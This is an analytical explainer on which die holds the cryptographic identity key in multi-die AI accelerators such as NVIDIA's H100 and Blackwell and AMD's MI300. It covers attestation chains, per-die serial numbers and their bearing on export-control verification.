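# Where identity is held in AI accelerators built from several dies

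## What identity means when one accelerator contains several dies

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which NVIDIA and AMD sell for data centres. Makers give an accelerator a digital identity by placing a secret number in its silicon. The accelerator can sign a message with that number, and someone in another country can recognise the chip by checking the signature. Until a few years ago, all of an accelerator's logic was usually on one die, a rectangle cut from a processed wafer. Many current accelerators have several dies, and a secret placed in one die is not in the others. The dies sit side by side or stacked in one package, the finished component that a server maker solders to a board.

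Suppose an official's register of exported accelerators lists one in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The official sends it a message over the network, receives a correctly signed answer, and wants to know whether the registered computing hardware is still at the place the answer came from. If the accelerator has one logic die, a valid signature mostly settles the question. If it has several, the same signature may leave doubt, and how much depends on which part holds the secret used for signing.

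### How a chip with one logic die answers

Engineers call a chip monolithic if all its logic is on one die. NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation, is monolithic, even though its package also contains memory. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how a remote party checks an H100, and most of the steps would work for any monolithic chip.

Identity begins in the factory with a key pair, made up of a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. NVIDIA burns a different private key into each H100's fuses, which are tiny elements on the die that the factory can set only once. It keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. Such a private key, held in hardware and used to sign fresh challenges, is called an identity key. Some chips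 need no key from outside because they have a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that uses small manufacturing variations to derive a different secret on each die.

NVIDIA then issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a device it made. Certificates form a chain in which a root key signs the certificates of intermediate keys, and an intermediate key signs the device's certificate. The verifier, the party that checks the answer, has to trust only the root key in advance. It should also check a revocation list of the certificates NVIDIA has withdrawn.

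Perhaps years later, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, as its challenge. In NVIDIA's scheme, the nonce is at least 128 bits long. An attacker can't reuse a recorded answer because it contains an old nonce.

The reply comes from the root of trust, the hardware block that holds the identity key and starts the chain of checks when the chip boots. The chip signs a report containing the nonce and a set of measurements, which are digests of its current firmware and settings. On the H100, the report is signed with an attestation key that the chip generates at each full reset, and the identity key signs a certificate for that key. The verifier follows the signatures from the report to the attestation key, then to the identity key, and up to NVIDIA's root. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values for that GPU model and driver version. The signed report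 is called an attestation, as is the whole exchange.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, covers much of this. It defines messages that let one component request another's certificate chain, challenge it and request signed measurements. NVIDIA's verification service checks the H100's evidence against that specification. SPDM can run between any two components that have the circuits for it, so in principle it could run between dies inside one package.

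How much does a good signature establish? Write the reply as

σ = Sign(k, n ‖ m),

where k is the private key, n the nonce, m the measurements, and ‖ means that the two are joined. (For the H100, k is the attestation key, which stands in for the identity key.) If σ passes the check against the public key, then something with access to k handled n after the verifier chose it. That is all the mathematics gives. To conclude that the registered hardware is present, the verifier needs two premises about the physical world.

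1. The key k is in one particular die and nowhere else.
2. That die is the hardware that does the computing.

The destruction of other copies at the factory supports premise 1, as does the difficulty of reading a secret out of fuses. Premise 1 is still an assumption, because Nertney puts "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the threats that the H100's confidential mode addresses. Premise 2 holds on a monolithic chip because the fuses and the arithmetic units are on the same piece of silicon, and nobody can remove one and leave the other working in place.

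An identity key is different from an identifier, though both are often called a "chip ID". An identifier is a readable number that names a part, such as a serial number on a lid or in a driver's output. The H100 has a per-device identifier that a verifier can use to look up the device's certificate. Identifiers are useful for stocktaking, but anyone who has read one can repeat it, and software between the part and the verifier can report any number its owner chooses. An identifier therefore gives a verifier no evidence that the part is present. To get evidence that at least the key is present, the verifier can request a signature over a fresh nonce.

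### What is inside a package

Premise 2 no longer holds for the generation after Hopper. NVIDIA describes its Blackwell Ultra GPU as two dies joined by a 10-terabyte-per-second link, with 208 billion transistors in total, compared with 80 billion on Hopper's single die. Programmers still address it as one GPU. Its memory comes in eight stacks of twelve memory dies each, although a correction note at the foot of the same NVIDIA page gives the number of stacks as twelve. If eight is right, and each stack sits on its own additional die, the package that a buyer calls one chip contains 106 dies.

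The parts do quite different jobs, and for identity the differences matter more than the number.

- A **compute die** carries the arithmetic units. AMD's drivers call it an XCD. It is the part that makes an accelerator worth smuggling.
- An **I/O die** carries links to the host processor, to memory and to other accelerators, and does little or no arithmetic. Where a package routes its host link through such a die, a verifier's challenge enters there.
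- A **base die** is a die on which other dies stand. In some products it doubles as the I/O die, as in AMD's MI300 series, where the compute dies sit on top of the dies that handle input and output.
- An **interposer** is a layer, often of silicon, that wires together dies standing side by side. A passive interposer has only wires and so cannot sign anything. An active one has transistors.
- The **package substrate** is the board-like layer at the bottom, which connects everything above it to the circuit board.
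- An **HBM stack** (high-bandwidth memory) is a pile of memory dies on a base die of its own. It holds the model's numbers while the compute dies work on them.

Makers accept this complication for three reasons. First, the machines that print circuits on wafers expose one rectangular field at a time, at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, so a single die can hardly exceed 858 square millimetres. Blackwell Ultra's two dies are each about as large as that limit allows, and a designer who wants more logic than one field holds has to add a die. Second, smaller dies are more likely to be free of defects. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D the density of defects. With an illustrative density of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 45% of eight-square-centimetre dies have no defects, against 67% of dies half that size. Two small dies are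 both good only 45% of the time, so the saving comes from testing them before assembly and discarding one bad small die instead of a whole large one. Third, different circuits suit different manufacturing processes. Arithmetic circuits gain from the newest and most expensive process, while the circuits that drive external links gain much less, and memory needs a process of its own, generally at another company.

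The dies in a multi-die accelerator come from different wafers, sometimes from different firms, and are joined only at the packaging plant. If a maker creates a key while a die is still on its wafer, the key identifies only that die. If the maker waits until after assembly, it can issue a certificate or keep a record that covers the whole package, but the key must still be held in a particular piece of silicon.

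### A model package and four places for the key

Real products differ in ways that make comparison difficult, so the placements below all refer to one simplified package. It has two compute dies, one I/O die, an interposer that joins them and four HBM stacks, all on a substrate. Each compute die does half of the arithmetic, and the I/O die carries the link to the host. The package has eight parts, counting each stack as one and excluding the substrate.

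If the I/O die holds the only identity key, a valid signature over a verifier's nonce is good evidence that the I/O die is present, but it is no evidence about the two compute dies. If one compute die holds the key instead, the signature is evidence of only half of the computing hardware. In either case, to conclude that the registered computing hardware is present, the verifier needs some reason to believe that the parts are still together. The concern is a transplant, in which someone moves a genuine part into another package and so separates the identity from the computing hardware. This involves no forgery, so every certificate remains valid.

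There are broadly three reasons to believe that the dies in a package have stayed together. The first is mechanical. It may be impossible to separate them and have both halves still work, or doing so may cost more than the result is worth. The second is cryptographic. In die-to-die authentication, the dies prove their identity to each other or to a lead die, which requires a key in each die. The third is a signed die list, in which the manufacturer states which dies belong in a given package. The list alone shows only which dies should be there. If its entries are identifiers, its value depends on whether something trustworthy inside the package reads the dies' identifiers and compares them with the list.

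A challenge could also test computing power directly by setting a task that only a full accelerator can finish in time. Passing would show that some fast enough accelerator did the task, but an unregistered one of the same model would also pass.

The comparison covers four placements of the identity key:

1. on a compute die;
2. on the I/O die;
3. in the interposer or in the package itself;
4. in every die.

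The first two approaches are cheap and rely heavily on the mechanical reason. The third is meant to tie identity to whatever holds the parts together. The fourth replaces some of the trust in glue and solder with cryptography, but it adds keys to make, certify and track.

### Who needs the answer

Customers who rent accelerators were among the first to need attestation. Before a hospital or bank sends confidential data to a GPU in someone else's building, its software should attest that GPU and stop if the check fails. Nertney wrote for these customers. They want to know that genuine silicon with sound firmware will handle their data, and they may care less about which country the GPU is in, which is the main concern of export-control officials.

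In the United States, a bill called the Chip Security Act would turn the officials' interest into a legal duty. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval the bill needed to join the annual defence package. Congress had yet to release or pass the package's final text.

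Accounts differ on whether the bill requires location verification. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional press release saying that it does. ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, reported that the committee's version does not require chipmakers to add location tracking or a remote off-switch. The passages of the committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) support ZDNet Korea's account, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. They allow a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, count periodic on-site audits as one, and give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Eastland describes the negotiated version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A chipmaker might therefore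 comply without an identity key.

The quoted passages also apply the duty to a "covered integrated circuit product", but they do not define which dies, or how many, must remain for a package to count as the same product. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A tag is ordinarily an identifier, and when a package has eight parts, someone will have to decide what to tag.

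The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could track chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

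NVIDIA has also built a tool for locating chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company showed it privately in late 2025, when an official explained that it would combine the confidential-computing functions of recent GPUs with the delay of messages to NVIDIA's servers. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that returns over fibre 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent cannot have come from more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the answer is credible because it is signed, this limit applies to the die that holds the key. It applies to the other dies only if they are still in the same package.

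The tool, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA (2026) presents it mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the health and inventory of their GPUs, with integrity checks and attestation as one of three functions. An open-source program on the customer's server sends readings to an NVIDIA cloud service. The attestation function uses a key, whereas a serial number that such a program passes on is only an identifier. Use was voluntary at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that NVIDIA then began to require enrolment from cloud companies in that region that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool of all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning firms whose main business is renting out accelerators. NVIDIA said this would let the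 firms verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office. It also said that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

The bureau had tightened its own rules earlier that month. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A reseller with a base in Malaysia told him it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. This suggests that the tool's results may soon matter commercially, whatever Congress does.

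NVIDIA has not said when foreign neoclouds must start using Fleet Intelligence or how auditors will establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The article also states that the tool collects readings from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware but offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, attestation is unavailable for Hopper, whose single logic die makes a signature hardest to separate from the computing hardware, and starts with Blackwell, the generation in which NVIDIA went from one die to two.

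## The case for putting identity on a compute die

Accelerators are registered because of their compute dies, which do the arithmetic. US export rules for advanced chips use processing performance as their main threshold, and a buyer who obtained only an I/O die or an interposer would have no useful computing power. A key inside a compute die therefore stays with the part that the registry is meant to track.

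Suppose the owner of the model package wants the data centre near Kuala Lumpur to keep answering challenges while the computing hardware works somewhere else. If the I/O die holds the key, the owner can leave that die behind and move both compute dies. If a compute die holds the key, that die has to stay for the site to keep answering, so the owner can move only half of the package's arithmetic capacity.

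A smuggler has no reason to let a diverted GPU respond to anyone, so the registry has to rely on missing answers. NVIDIA's GPUs can compute without attesting. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes attestation as a condition for running programs only in confidential mode, which the operator chooses to switch on. A key on the compute die therefore does not stop diverted hardware from working, but the registry stops getting answers from the registered site once that die has left.

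The argument weakens as the number of compute dies grows. If a package has n equal compute dies and only one holds a key, a valid signature is direct evidence only of that die, which does 1/n of the arithmetic.

NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU has all 160 of its streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the arithmetic units, on two large dies. NVIDIA describes no separate I/O die, so a key in Blackwell's main logic has to be in a compute die. Rubin, the next generation, has separate I/O dies, where NVIDIA could put the key instead. Blackwell's attestation scheme was designed for a GPU with one die, and it is easiest to follow there.

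### The chain on Hopper

NVIDIA built the scheme over several generations. According to NVIDIA, its GPUs have authenticated their own firmware since the Volta V100, and Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware and defences against induced faults. Hopper added the on-die root of trust and a boot process that records measurements for attestation.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how these pieces fit together. The fullest public account comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who studied the H100 independently of NVIDIA. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) gave a first reconstruction, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) revised it. The two papers share authors and many sources, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

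Three small processors on the H100 die matter for identity. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks code for the others. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU, manages its resources and answers SPDM messages. The Secure Processor (SEC2) handles protected data and commands in confidential mode. On the account that Gu and colleagues give, they start in this order:

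1. The FSP's boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon, checks the FSP's firmware. On boards with an external security chip, that chip checks the same firmware first.
2. The driver on the host tells the FSP where to find the GSP's first piece of replaceable code and supplies its hash, public key and signature. The FSP copies the code, verifies it and lets it run.
3. That code loads the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.
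4. The GSP starts SEC2. The handover takes place inside the GPU, and its details are not public.

Each boot stage verifies the next stage's code before running it. Someone who controls the host can withhold firmware or offer an older signed version, but can't get the GPU to accept code that NVIDIA never signed. This bears on whether a Blackwell die could work by itself.

NVIDIA calls the H100's identity key the device identity key. During boot, the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of particular firmware, so changing that firmware changes the attestation key, even on the same die. The verifier checks that a firmware identifier in the attestation key's certificate matches the one in the report, so that a key derived under one firmware version can't support a report about another.

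Gu and colleagues extracted a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for the attestation key and one for the device identity. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It requests the report only after validating the chain.

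The report has 64 measurement records, and the verifier downloads their reference values in files that NVIDIA signs. A match shows that the GPU is in a state NVIDIA expects for its driver and firmware versions. The signatures provide the evidence of which GPU it is.

### A security chip outside the package

The external security chip makes it less clear what "root of trust" refers to. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, a user asked which component anchors trust in the H100. The respondent, whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer, gave the boot order above and wrote "if present" after the external chip. Gu and colleagues identify that chip as Microchip's CEC1736, a controller on the circuit board.

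The engineer considered the external chip the more fundamental of the two roots because it starts first. It controls the board's flash memory, which stores firmware, and checks what is written to it. It can also attest itself and the flash contents over a separate management channel. In the same answer, the engineer said that the external chip authenticates and loads firmware for the FSP but does not sign the GPU's attestation report.

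Although it makes sense for firmware security to trust whatever starts first, the useful root of trust for identity is the one that is hardest to separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. A security chip on the circuit board is a poor candidate because its signature is evidence only that the chip itself is present. If someone replaced the GPU package beside it, the chip would still have its key and could still sign. An inspector who receives an attestation from an NVIDIA board therefore has to check which device's certificate it leads to, since a valid answer from the board's security chip would not show where any compute die is.

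### What the outside researchers could see

Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and passed one to a protected virtual machine. They modified the open-source kernel driver to record the order in which it launched the processors. They also intercepted functions in the driver and in nvTrust, NVIDIA's public attestation software, to collect certificates and reports.

The researchers had little access to the GPU's internals. In one experiment, they read the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally sees the GPU's control registers, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero, and only 1,042 of about 4.2 million returned a value that was neither zero nor an error code. This helps customers who want to keep the host out, but it also prevents outsiders from watching the fused key in use. The researchers had to rely on patents, talks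 and the forum thread for the internal steps.

| Question | Best available answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In what order does the driver launch the processors? | FSP, then GSP | Gu and colleagues recorded it on an H100 |
| How long is the certificate chain? | Five certificates, two of them from the GPU | They extracted it on an H100 |
| Which processor can use the fused key? | SEC2 alone | NVIDIA's patents; no direct observation |
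| Which processor produces the signed report? | SEC2, FSP or GSP | The patents, a conference talk and the forum thread each name a different one |
| How does the GSP verify SEC2's firmware? | Probably with an NVIDIA signature | Stated as speculation by Gu and colleagues in 2025 |
| Does Blackwell boot differently? | SEC2 can also start the GSP | Gu and colleagues read it in driver code and tested no Blackwell GPU |

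The sources give conflicting accounts of which processor signs the attestation report. In the patents, only SEC2 can access the identity key, and it is responsible for the report. A talk by NVIDIA staff assigns attestation to the FSP. In the forum thread, the engineer wrote that a section of the GSP's software signs the message. Gu and colleagues also report that the H100's device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM.

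The GSP looks like the best guess for where the H100 holds its identity. The forum answer and the certificate both point to it, and both concern the H100 itself, whereas companies write patents to cover many possible designs. The boot order also fits poorly with the patents. If the GSP starts before SEC2 and the GSP's boot ROM already uses the device identity, it is hard to see how SEC2 could be the only processor with access to the key. NVIDIA might have an arrangement that reconciles these accounts, but it has not described one.

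Gu and colleagues conclude that the choice makes no difference to security, because all the candidates are inside the trusted boundary. On an H100 it makes no difference to identity either, because the three processors and the arithmetic units share one die. In a package with two compute dies, the signing processor is on only one of them, and the trusted boundary no longer matches a single die.

### Which of Blackwell's dies signs

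Very little changed for customers. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the attestation process for one Blackwell GPU is identical to Hopper's, with the same software, verification steps and structure of results. The scheme is also in commercial use, since NVIDIA lists single-GPU confidential mode as generally available on the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU.

After checking a GPU's evidence, the verification software returns its results as named statements called claims. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists one hardware model and one "universal entity ID" for each GPU, and has one claim for the certificate chain behind the attestation report. None of the claims refers to a die.

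NVIDIA currently chooses to treat the GPU as the smallest thing that has an identity, but the format would let it add a token for each die, or an array of die identifiers, without redesigning the system. The verification service already returns an overall result with a separate signed token for each device, and NVIDIA gives a GPU and a switch as examples. The list of claims also includes an optional array for the connections between GPUs and switches.

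Three internal arrangements would fit what customers see:

- NVIDIA could have put a key in only one of the two dies.
- It could have put a key in both and use only one of them.
- Both dies could have keys, and the signing die could authenticate the other during boot before it signs for the whole GPU.

An outside verifier would receive one certificate chain and one report in all three arrangements. The last arrangement would give cryptographic evidence of both dies, while the other two would give direct evidence of only one.

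The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which NVIDIA updated for Blackwell in August 2025, does not settle the matter. It refers to an on-die root of trust and uses the singular phrase "the key fused onto the GPU" for both Hopper and Blackwell. That wording fits a design with one active key, but NVIDIA could equally have written it for Hopper and left it unchanged when adding Blackwell.

The white paper, the attestation example and the claims list do not specify which Blackwell die signs or whether the other die has a key. NVIDIA may have explained this in other documents or to customers under confidentiality agreements. The omission is also weak evidence about the design because parts of the documentation are out of date. One claim in the current list still checks that the GPU's architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", though NVIDIA tells Blackwell customers to use the same claims.

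The layout is only weak evidence of which die signs the report. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has a single 16-lane PCI Express interface to the host, and a challenge sent over it presumably reaches one die first. That die would be the natural one to manage the boot and sign the report. But the link between the dies is far faster than a short challenge needs, so the signing processor could just as well be on the other die.

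### Two slots for factory identifiers

NVIDIA's firmware interface provides a better clue. *gpu: nova-core: gsp: Retrieve GSP static info to gather GPU information* (Popple and Fernandes, November 2025) is a proposed patch that lets Nova, an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, request fixed facts about the GPU from the GSP. The patch includes the layout of the reply for firmware release 570.144, including an array named `ecidInfo` with two entries.

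An ECID is an identifier that the factory writes into a die. Chipmakers commonly use such identifiers to record the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Each entry in NVIDIA's array has three 32-bit words (96 bits), which is more than enough for that purpose. If NVIDIA's ECIDs work this way, any two dies must have different ones, so a GPU made from two dies needs somewhere to report both.

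The rest of the reply describes a single GPU, which makes this reading more plausible. It has one GPU name, one block for the GPU's general identifier and one for the product version, but the ECID appears twice, so NVIDIA evidently expected some GPUs to have two. Blackwell hardware also uses this structure. During the review, the developer John Hubbard mentioned that he was testing with a GB200, a Blackwell product, and that the patch had truncated its long name.

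But the array shows only that there is room for two identifiers. Its size is fixed, and the structure also has fields for Titan, Quadro and mobile products, so a GPU with one die would return the same two slots and could leave one empty. No comment in the code explains the second entry. It might belong to a companion chip, or NVIDIA might have reserved it for a product it never sold. The patch extracts only the GPU's name, and nobody in the discussion published ECID values from a real GPU.

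Reading the array on an H100 and a B200 would largely settle this. If the second entry were empty on several H100s but held a different value on every B200, the natural explanation would be that each die has its own identifier.

Even that result would not prove that there is a second identity key, because an ECID is only an identifier. The factory can write one into a die to track defects without ever giving the die a secret. This reply also contains no signature over the two entries. If the signing die read the second ECID directly and included it in the signed report, a verifier could compare it with a signed die list. NVIDIA's published claims contain no field for a second ECID.

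### The die that does not sign

If only one Blackwell die signs, one objection is that its signature also covers a second die that has not proved its identity. The two dies make up one GPU when they leave the factory, but the verifier has to establish whether they still do. A defender of NVIDIA's approach can reply that the boot process measures the second die, or that the second die is useless without the one that signs. Either could be true, but there is little public evidence for either.

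The signing die could measure its neighbour during boot by checking that it is connected and correctly configured, then put a hash of the result in the report. With 64 records available, there may well be space for this. But Gu and colleagues describe the records only in general terms, and the GPU they studied had no second die. NVIDIA's claims show whether the measurements match the reference values, but not which parts of the GPU each measurement covers.

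This kind of measurement also couldn't reveal that someone had replaced the second die with another genuine one. The reference values are the same for every GPU that runs a given version, so a record that matches them on every GPU can't depend on anything unique to one die. If a record does cover the second die, a match would show only that a die of the right type was present in the right state. The verifier could detect a replacement only if the GPU reported something specific to the individual die and the verifier knew what to expect.

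How much this matters depends on what the registry counts. If it counts complete GPUs, exchanging one genuine second die for another may do little harm, because the site still has a full accelerator for every valid answer. It is more serious if the signing die can pass attestation without a working second die. Half of the GPU's compute could then be elsewhere while the site continued to attest as a complete B200. Evidence that the report depends on the second die being present would resolve this concern, even if nobody could tell which die it was.

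The claim that the second die can't run alone has somewhat better support. NVIDIA describes the two dies as sharing a cache and a coherent view of memory, so a program on either die sees the same data. This shows that NVIDIA designed them to work together, but one of them may still be able to run alone.

If the two dies have the same design, each would have its own security processors and fuses. The second die would then depend on the first only because of its settings and firmware, or because of how the package wires it to the host. If NVIDIA put the security processors on only one die, the other would depend on it much more fundamentally, because it would lack that hardware. NVIDIA's overview gives the dies' size and describes the link between them, but does not say whether they have the same design.

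Blackwell Ultra can be divided into as many as seven isolated instances for different customers, such as two instances with 140 gigabytes of memory each. This does not prove that each die can run alone, because the partitions exist inside a complete GPU that has already booted, and NVIDIA does not say that the boundary between two large instances follows the boundary between the dies.

Secure boot provides the strongest support for putting identity on a compute die. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the hardware runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Even if a lone second die had every circuit it needed, its owner couldn't write firmware to make it work, and would need NVIDIA firmware that already accepts a GPU with one die. It is not publicly known whether Blackwell's firmware does, but a company that wanted to sell partly defective packages as cheaper products would have a commercial reason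 to allow it.

Secure boot would not stop a second die from working with a different signing die. That signing die could come from a package whose own second die had failed, and the new pair would attest under the signing die's identity. In a one-key design, the number of signing dies therefore limits how many GPUs can attest, while second dies can be swapped without affecting the signature.

Where identity is held may not matter if the package is too hard to open. Gu and colleagues describe opening a modern GPU package as technically hard and likely to ruin the silicon. They are discussing attackers who want to read secrets from a working GPU, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis, as NVIDIA does from its security goals. Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer from the operator of a data centre, who usually wants the GPU to keep working. An owner evading export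 controls has different aims and unlimited time with the hardware, so it can't be assumed that physical attacks are safe to exclude there too.

NVIDIA could resolve most of the uncertainty without changing the hardware, by stating what the boot measurements cover and whether a B200 with a disabled second die can still produce a valid report. Until it does, a registry could combine the signature with a timed computing task that needs both dies, though another accelerator in the same rack could do the missing die's share of the work.

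## The case for putting identity on the I/O die

Engineers have several reasons to put the key on the I/O die, even though a key there gives no direct evidence of the compute dies. In the model package, the verifier's challenge already arrives at the I/O die, which could answer even while the compute dies are switched off.

The I/O die can also start first, so a security processor on it can check the compute dies' firmware before they run and refuse to start them if the check fails. Where memory also connects through the I/O die, everything the compute dies read or write crosses it, so the I/O die could count the traffic to each compute die and put the totals in its signed report. Those totals would be some evidence that the compute dies are present and working, which a key on one compute die can't provide about the others.

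The remaining reasons concern cost. A security block is mainly a small processor, some fixed code and a bank of fuses, which gain little from the newest manufacturing process. The maker must redesign and retest the fuses for each new process, so putting them on the die that changes least often saves work. One block on the I/O die can also serve two compute dies or eight. If the block goes on a compute die instead, the maker must either include it in every copy of that die and leave most of the blocks idle, or design a special compute die to carry it.

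### AMD's stacked accelerators

AMD's Instinct MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, has eight compute dies, or XCDs. Smith and Alla (2024) report in *AMD Instinct MI300X Generative AI Accelerator and Platform Architecture* that it has 153 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 5-nanometre and 6-nanometre processes. The XCDs use the 5-nanometre process and the I/O dies use the 6-nanometre one. Two XCDs sit on each of the four I/O dies, so the I/O die is also the base die. AMD's driver calls it an AID, short for active interposer die, because it has its own transistors and connects the dies on top of it. A passive silicon interposer underneath connects the four AIDs to each other and to eight HBM stacks.

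An XCD alone would have no route to memory or a host. According to HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal*, each AID connects to two HBM stacks. The package also has 128 external lanes, half of which can carry either PCI Express or AMD's Infinity Fabric protocol.

AMD has already used this I/O die with different sets of compute dies. The MI300A, a version with built-in CPU cores, has six XCDs and three CPU dies of a design also used in AMD's server processors. A key on an AID would work for both products. In the later MI350 generation, AMD cut the number of I/O dies from four to two but kept them at 6 nanometres while moving the XCDs to a newer process. This supports the argument that the I/O die changes more slowly.

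If AID 0, one of the four I/O dies in an MI300X, held the only key, its signature would not be direct evidence of any of the accelerator's 304 compute units, the blocks that contain its arithmetic circuits. If nobody can detach an XCD from its AID and have both still work, the signature would be indirect evidence of the two XCDs on AID 0, which hold a quarter of the compute units. On the same assumption, a key in one of those XCDs would cover the same quarter, and it would still be direct evidence of that XCD's 38 compute units if the assumption failed. Stacking therefore lets a key on the I/O die cover as much as a key on a compute die, but no more. In the MI350, which has four XCDs on each I/O die, either placement would cover half the compute units on the same assumption.

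### Twenty-four slots for serial numbers

AMD's Linux driver shows how the company identifies individual dies. In *drm/amd/pm: Update SMUv13.0.6 PMFW headers*, AMD engineer Lijo Lazar added three arrays to the table in which the MI300's power-management firmware reports temperatures, clock speeds and similar readings. Each 64-bit entry holds what AMD calls a public serial number.

| Field | Entries | Dies in an MI300X | Dies in an MI300A | What the driver stores |
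|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PublicSerialNumber_AID` | 4 | 4 | 4 | Every entry, and AID 0's again for the whole device |
| `PublicSerialNumber_XCD` | 8 | 8 | 6 | Every entry |
| `PublicSerialNumber_CCD` (CPU dies) | 12 | 0 | 3 | Nothing |

The last column comes from a separate change by Lazar, *drm/amd/pm: Add unique ids for SMUv13.0.6 SOCs*. It makes the driver copy the AID and XCD serial numbers when it sets up the accelerator, then record AID 0's number as the whole device's. Lazar did the same for the MI350 generation, with the comment "use AID0 serial number by default". The array for CPU dies has room for three on each AID, more than the MI300A uses, and the driver ignores it. The table has no serial numbers for HBM stacks.

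Software that reads only the device-wide number therefore identifies an MI300X by its AID 0. If someone could replace the other three AIDs and all eight XCDs, that number would stay the same. The other eleven numbers would change, so anyone checking them against a registry of all twelve could detect the replacement.

The driver also provides a `unique_id` file. *Misc AMDGPU driver information*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says this ID persists "from machine to machine". On the MI300 it is presumably AID 0's number. A separate `serial_number` file contains a number from the data a manufacturer stores with a replaceable unit, such as an accelerator board. An export register should record which of the two numbers it holds, because someone could solder a different package to the board without changing the serial number.

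All of these are identifiers, and Lazar's code receives the serial numbers without a signature. But the table shows that firmware in the package can gather a serial number from every compute die, which an internal check would need to do.

### Where AMD's secure processor sits

AMD calls its root of trust the AMD Secure Processor, formerly the Platform Security Processor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on confidential computing with AMD's server processors, describes it as a small Arm processor that runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores. It signs attestation reports with a key it derives from fuses set in the factory.

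Much less information is public about AMD's Instinct line. Smith and Alla's slides list "SPDM attestation, measurement" among the security features of the MI300X platform, a board with eight accelerators. Something on that board can therefore answer an SPDM challenge, perhaps each accelerator or perhaps a controller like the external security chip beside NVIDIA's H100. The slides do not name a die that holds an attestation key.

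AMD uses AID 0's serial number for the whole device, which hints that the key might be there too. Naming a package after the die that starts and manages it would make sense. But AMD could also have chosen AID 0 because every member of the family has one, while the numbers of XCDs and CPU dies vary, so the serial number alone doesn't establish where the key is.

AMD's server processors provide better evidence because outside researchers have examined their secure processors in detail. AMD also changed how it divides the server processors into dies, which allows a comparison of where identity was held before and after the change.

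### From four secure processors to a central I/O die

AMD's first EPYC server processor, code-named Naples, had no separate I/O die. According to WikiChip, a processor reference site, it had four identical dies, each with eight cores and a quarter of the package's memory and I/O interfaces. AMD sold the same die in its Ryzen desktop processors.

Werling, Buhren and Eichner, in *Uncover, Understand, Own*, reverse-engineered the secure processor's firmware and confirmed that every Naples die had one of these processors. A server with two four-die Naples packages therefore had eight, and the firmware included functions for communication between them. The secure processor on die 0, the master, coordinated the start-up of the whole platform.

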